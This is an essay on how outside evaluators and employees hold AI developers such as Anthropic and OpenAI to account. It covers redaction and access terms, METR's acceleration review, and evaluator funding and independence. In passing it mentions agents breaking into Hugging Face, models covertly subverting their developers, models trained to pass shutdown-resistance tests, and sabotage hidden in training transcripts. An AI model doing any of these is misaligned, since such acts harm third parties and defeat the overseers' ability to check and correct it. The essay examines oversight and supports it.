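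In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles they will judge it by and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. In the mapping stage, they identify who is involved in building the system, interview the engineers and start listing the ways it could fail. Then they use a checklist to collect documents, including a datasheet that describes the training data and a model card, which briefly states what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups.

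The auditors first test the system in the fourth stage. They try to make it fail, as an attacker or an unlucky user might, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on a plan for reducing the risks, and compile a summary report and a history of the design decisions. Management then decides whether to go ahead.

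Later practice resembles parts of this process, though developers may not have taken them directly from the paper. System cards grew out of model cards and are longer. Red teaming is now routine, the frameworks rank dangers by severity, and risk reports serve much the same purpose as the summary report, except that a version of them is public. Developers have been slower to adopt the first two stages. Their public reports on new models include little about social impacts and rarely assess who could be harmed.

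One reason is that a general-purpose model has no single use. Raji and her colleagues could identify a particular set of families who would suffer if a child-abuse tool made a mistake. It is much harder for the developer of a chatbot that anyone can adapt to work out who would be harmed. The developer may assume that the hospital or the welfare office will do it, while the hospital, as in the invented case, may assume that the developer already has.

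Raji and her colleagues also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that staying objective is difficult. They saw internal audits as a complement to external ones.

### METR's check on Anthropic's August report

Readers of a developer's report can rarely compare it with what the company knew. On 5 November 2026, METR published such a comparison, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August report and a good deal of other internal data.

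This section concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, the next one arrives sooner and the staff have less time to check it. Anthropic has set a threshold for this speedup. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These protections are therefore already due if the models have crossed the threshold.

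*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's assessment. In the public version, Anthropic described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

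Over a year, a company working at 1.97 times the old pace falls short of the twofold threshold by about 11 days' worth of progress at the old pace. Nobody can measure research progress that precisely. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because companies set early warning thresholds so that models cross them before the danger arrives. METR did object that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

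Anthropic's wording is defensible as a statement of its best estimate, but its omission of the doubt is harder to defend. Readers of the public version learned that the company was below its threshold, but not that the company thought it might have reached it. That doubt was the most useful information for anyone relying on the report to know whether the promised protections were due.

A longer companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), revisited the question three months later. Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a composite of benchmarks had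 been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

With a range that wide, measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The answer also depends on whether gains from causes other than AI count. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, with causes such as hiring making up the rest. If the pace has doubled, that estimate means AI alone raised it from 1 to 1.8, which is below the threshold, but Anthropic has crossed the threshold if a doubling from any cause counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the evidence and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company does seem to have crossed it.

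Others can't easily settle the point, because Anthropic had the right to redact both documents and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the companion study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were removed because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety argument, but both would justify removing the same passages, so a reader can't tell which one led to the redactions. McCandlish is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose holder shared the release decision under the 2024 policy, so the same person provides the internal check and the public defence.

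Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors would have welcomed the news that it was moving twice as fast, so it would be too simple to say that the company was hiding bad news from the market.

METR had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the section on misalignment more favorably in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

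METR could not make Anthropic correct the August report or bring the protections forward. In response to METR's criticism, McCandlish did promise that the company would produce its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy, and take new steps on safety and security. But Anthropic chose to invite METR in, and it will also decide what, if anything, to do next.

### Employees as a channel of accountability

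Even an evaluator with good access depends on employees to explain what the data mean and to mention things the evaluator didn't think to ask about. For its study of Anthropic, METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. Employees can also object internally or bypass their managers and go to the board, but all of this works only as long as they think it is safe to speak up.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Around the start of October, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

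Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers gave him this reason only verbally and without details, and that "talking to METR was my job". He suspected that another motive was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not make the same claim about her own case, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next".

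OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed in their public letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

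Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI's explanation could be true. A company that opens its records to outsiders needs staff who keep to the agreed limits, and an employee can be right about safety and still share a document improperly. The employees' account could also be true, because managers can easily apply a rule about sensitive information selectively when the job consists of discussing such information with outsiders. If managers gave Korbak nothing in writing, he had no specific allegation to respond to.

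The dispute has a precedent at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team. Both had helped design the internal audit described in the 2020 paper. Gebru left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

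The three OpenAI employees sent their letter to the board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. This was sensible because the board is the only internal body with power over the executives. The employees asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety staff, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but the public reply came from its research leaders rather than the board.

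The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking, whatever the real reason for them. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to public authorities or managers, so they may not cover something as ordinary as an engineer answering an evaluator's question. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with disputes heard by someone other than their own managers, would protect both the engineer and the company's secrets.

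## Outside evaluators: what they may see and publish

Before outside evaluators start work inside an AI company, they agree with it on which models and records they can examine, whom they can interview, how long they have and what they can publish. These terms can make the findings of two equally careful evaluators differ greatly in value, and a reader can't judge that value from the findings alone.

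For years these arrangements were loose. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as trials of informal procedures, and said it did not yet have formal agreements guaranteeing access. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

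### What evaluators can see

Evaluators need access to the model, and what they can learn depends on which version they get. A developer produces many versions during training, called checkpoints, and adds safeguards to the one it sells. If testers fail to get dangerous help from the version on sale, they learn that its safeguards held against them, but little about what the model could do for somebody who stole it and removed the safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its release. Its staff said they would need to test the final version and further train it themselves before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the launch.

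Test results can also be impossible to interpret without the company's records. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gives the example of tests that check whether a model resists being shut down (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*). A model that allows shutdown in the test might do so everywhere, or its developer might have trained it to do well on that kind of test. The results would look the same in both cases, so Steidley wants evaluators to see the training data and the logs of earlier tests.

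Evaluators who are given enough data may still lack the time to analyse it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They spent six days there in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they warned that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

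Suppose a training run produced 10 million transcripts, and evaluators on a short visit have time to read 3,000 of them, chosen at random. If they find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, which could still mean up to about 10,000 cases. This calculation doesn't apply if the company chooses which transcripts they read. AI agents can search far more of the transcripts, provided they recognise sabotage when they find it.

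Evaluators also depend on employees, who "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). A company that picks the interviewees can leave out the engineer who disagrees with the official account. It may do this unintentionally, because managers will naturally suggest people who are good at explaining the work. An evaluator who has to ask permission for each conversation also shows management where the investigation is heading.

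### What evaluators can publish

Evaluators who see private information usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep it secret. A broad agreement can also cover the terms of their access. Readers then don't know whether an evaluator who reports no sabotage searched a whole training run or a few hundred transcripts that the company supplied.

A redaction right lets the developer remove information from the report before publication. Removing a customer's name does little harm, but removing the evidence leaves readers to judge the conclusion by the evaluator's reputation alone. Redactions can also mislead when every remaining sentence is true, for instance if the developer removes only the evidence for unwelcome findings.

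A right to delay publication can make a report useless even if its text is unchanged. If the hospital in the invented case signs its contract in March, a report in May that the chatbot misses emergencies will come too late to inform that decision and will mainly help hospitals that have not yet signed.

A veto, the power to stop publication altogether, distorts the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators each review a model and five find serious problems. If developers block three of those five reports, the public sees seven reports, only two of which report serious problems. The apparent rate of serious problems falls from 50% to 29%.

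Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their concern was reasonable, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a technique that halves the time needed to build a better model is valuable to competitors, but anyone trying to judge how quickly the dangers are growing also needs to know about it.

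### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four assessors

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

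METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

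OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, behavior Apollo calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

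METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run and also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring. The research lab Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help analyse and debug models during training.

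| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with office space at the company | Six Apollo staff for four months; OpenAI approves the members of many teams |
| Subject | METR: risks, incidents and safety practices. Lowest tier: narrow questions | One agreed subject or set of claims for each assessor |
| Models and data | METR: roughly what the risk teams see, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What each assessment needs; OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
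| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Veto | Lowest tier only | None over Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo needs confirmation before it publishes what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories in the upper two tiers | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
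| Public comment on redactions | METR can dispute them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably guards against publishing gossip. But Apollo will most need an employee's word for things that aren't in the records, where OpenAI has the most control over what Apollo can publish.

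On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics soon pointed out that the November terms did not provide it. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx noted that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

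OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the list. In its announcement, it had offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a more modest claim than Altman's and probably an accurate one. It also acknowledged, in a footnote that Mother Jones noticed, that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

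The critics are right about the promise. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack account could not do most jobs at a software company. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's commitment, which seems fair. In its terms with Apollo, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they could make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This protection is useful, but Apollo will have trouble enforcing it because it would have to know what OpenAI had withheld and why.

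Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison reflects badly on the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades, while six people at a leading AI company would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

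A bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank doesn't invite its examiner and can't end the visit. But American examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public learns more from METR than depositors learn from examiners.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

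METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what a high-access evaluation can tell the public. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it a week later, on 5 November, so the redaction process can't have delayed it much. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

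Access clearly improved METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a small model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Nobody outside the company could have measured these models without access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them had finished training between July and October.

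METR also questioned some of the evidence it saw. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

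Readers can follow these parts of the argument but not most of the rest. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Mowshowitz points out that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that might slow progress. METR found no evidence of any bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outside criticism would have helped most here. An economist who studies chip supply, for example, might have noticed a bottleneck that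 METR overlooked, but could not check an analysis that Anthropic had removed.

METR acknowledged that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement more than it thinks ideal for a question this important. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence for themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. METR's judgement also wasn't unanimous, since Brinsa attributes the estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed to most of the staff who worked on the study.

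Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions as a trade-off. In his post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also stressed that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions and that he shared many of them.

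His argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to let only one outside organisation see it. A second evaluator, or a government institute, could examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it agreed with METR. Competitors would learn nothing, and the public would no longer depend on a single team's judgement.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic redacts material because it is sensitive or because it is unwelcome. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review of its section on misalignment, perhaps because an account of misbehaving models gives competitors little help in training better ones. But that review was also the more favourable one, which could also explain why Anthropic left it intact.

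The study also doesn't show how Anthropic's newer terms will work. McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, which should leave METR free to publish more. How much more is uncertain, because the categories include some details of model architecture, and an explanation of why research has sped up could easily involve such details.

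### The open letter's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The companies had already promised to embed evaluators, but neither had yet announced its terms. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, a co-author of *Who Audits the Auditors?* The letter sets five conditions, on independence, variety, transparency, retaliation and access.

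To count as independent under the letter, evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Leading developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. METR has editorial control at Anthropic, except over redactions. SecureBio does not, because Anthropic must approve what it publishes. Apollo controls its conclusions at OpenAI but not how it uses what employees tell it. Goodfire meets these conditions least well. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

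OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety. The letter calls for several organisations that work on different risks and are free to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. OpenAI has four, though all of them start with alignment and safeguards. Anthropic has one with high access and a few others at an early stage. But METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, writing that the August risk report understated the acceleration.

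The transparency condition is the most demanding. Developers should limit their non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators talk directly to the board, and allow the release of evidence as well as findings, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Both companies let evaluators describe their access and its limits, which improves on a broad non-disclosure agreement. The letter helps less with the release of evidence than it seems to, because McCandlish could defend every redaction in METR's study as protecting intellectual property or public safety, and the letter names nobody to decide whether he is right.

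Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Neither company's reported terms include such protection. A developer can retaliate more quietly by not renewing access. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the current review is finished. Anthropic may only want to see how a new partnership goes, but SecureBio now has a reason to avoid annoying the company it is reviewing. Apollo's four-month pilot creates a similar incentive.

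Lastly, the letter asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, although Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. OpenAI's terms clearly fail this condition because they restrict access to both material and people.

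Three of the signatories work at Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They signed in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fall short of what the letter asks for. Accepting them wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because an evaluator that turns down weak terms gets no access, and the developer can invite a less demanding one. Evaluators may need to refuse together to get better terms, and the letter at least gives them a common list of terms to ask for.

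### Where this leaves affected groups

Only developers and evaluators are parties to these agreements, and no evaluator in either programme represents patients, defendants, students or any other group on whom deployers use the models. The letter would not change this, because its condition on differing viewpoints specifies organisations with deep technical expertise. That would exclude most patients' associations, however much their members know about how the use of these models affects patients.

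Affected people can read what evaluators publish after the company has made its redactions, but nobody has to send them a report or answer their questions about it. They also have no way to add questions to an evaluation. METR chose what to ask about research acceleration. It drew on its own article about what it thinks the public needs to understand about the loss of control over AI, according to the German translation of its study in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. OpenAI and its assessors agreed on subversion, monitoring and alignment as topics. These choices are reasonable, since patients would suffer with everybody else if a developer lost control of its models, but a hospital could not learn from any of these reports whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack.

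The letter does call for embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, and METR can report on incidents at Anthropic. In principle, METR could investigate a case like that of the woman whom the hospital's invented chatbot classified as not urgent, if that chatbot ran on an Anthropic model. It would have no duty to do so, even if she asked. The exclusion of customer data would also apply, because the record of her conversation belongs to the hospital's account. That exclusion protects her privacy but keeps METR from seeing the best evidence of what went wrong. She and the hospital would both have to agree to release the record, and the hospital may have reasons to refuse.

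## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators

A developer that invites an evaluator in can invite a different one next time, and this can change the published findings even if nobody lies. Suppose that, given the same borderline evidence about a model, two of five honest teams would conclude that the risk was too high. A team picked at random would have a 40% chance of reaching that conclusion. A developer that has read all five teams' earlier reports can pick one of the other three and get a sincere, favourable report every time.

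An evaluator may rely on regular contracts from one company, hold shares in it or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that any of these can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. A client that also buys consulting from its auditor can quietly punish strictness by cancelling the consulting and keeping the audit.

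An evaluator's ties to a developer through donors and friends are harder to see than direct payments. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on a donor who owns part of the developer, and its staff may have friends or former colleagues there. Friendship probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of it was in METR's study of Anthropic, because people give their friends the benefit of the doubt.

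### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a two-year trial among factories in Gujarat, India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report on it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

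The economists worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so that no plant could reward or punish its auditor. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the recheck results.

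Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but rechecks showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

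This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the reports and that the new one largely fixed them. The evidence about any single change is weaker because the economists introduced most of the changes together. Copying only the central fund might achieve much less than 80%.

AI evaluation also lacks several conditions that made the reform work. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on a model, but nobody could check METR's judgement that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed in the same way. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The plants also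 had a reason to clean up, because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. Changing who pays might make an AI evaluation more honest without making the developer act on it.

The Gujarat auditors were commercial firms competing for their clients' fees, so the result applies best to AI evaluators that developers pay. It probably applies less to a non-profit that takes no money from developers, though the hope of being invited back could influence it in much the same way as a fee.

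### Where the money comes from in 2026

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and lives mostly on donations. Its first large grant, about $17 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, came through a funding initiative housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Its listed donors now include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, a stricter rule than it once had. Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, had written that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR still accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for model use, and uses them for its own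 research and for evaluations.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These figures count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude former employees. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, which few readers could have found for themselves. The policy also allows Transluce to accept paid work from developers, but it had done none when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

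Apollo Research, another of the four, thinks evaluators should charge. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients to pay a fair market rate, and it refuses fees that depend on the outcome and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. There is a decent case for charging, because when evaluators work for nothing, charities subsidise some of the most valuable companies in the world, and the supply of evaluations depends on what a few donors care about. But a client that chooses and pays its evaluator has the same arrangement that Gujarat plants had with their auditors before the reform.

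The largest commercial arrangement is between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test its models and safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture described the same sum more loosely, as money for "AI safety", so it shouldn't be read as the fee for an evaluation.

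Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It also has a wider partnership with Accenture, made public in December 2025, which includes a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business, set out in an open letter that came out on the day of the announcement.

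Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation work, since an investment of $200 million a year is about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The bigger worry is that Accenture makes money by helping companies deploy AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources rather than direct payment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and the agreement lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators and Accenture work for other developers.

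A commercial evaluator can also work for the buyer of an AI system. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. A hospital could hire such a firm to find a chatbot's faults before buying it. The firm would still answer to the hospital, not the patients, and might not mention a risk that the hospital was willing to accept.

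### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Three of the standard's clauses deal with money and relationships.

Clause 2.2 bars the company providing the system from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and clause 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators also have a checklist of particular conflicts to consider, including shares held by or in the companies concerned and staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Only clause 2.2 rules out a relationship. Clauses 2.3 and 2.4 allow an evaluator with a serious conflict to meet the standard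 if it has a policy and discloses the conflict.

Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest and leaves loopholes that medical journals closed long ago. One is the word "simultaneously" in the prompt about employment, which allows an evaluator who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, to truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one person who worked on METR's November study of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. The checklist for a METR report that covered OpenAI also did not mention that one contributor had recently left OpenAI.

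Clause 2.2 covers control of an evaluator by the company under evaluation, but not by that company's competitors. In theory, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, or Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI, without breaching it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could continue the assessment. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

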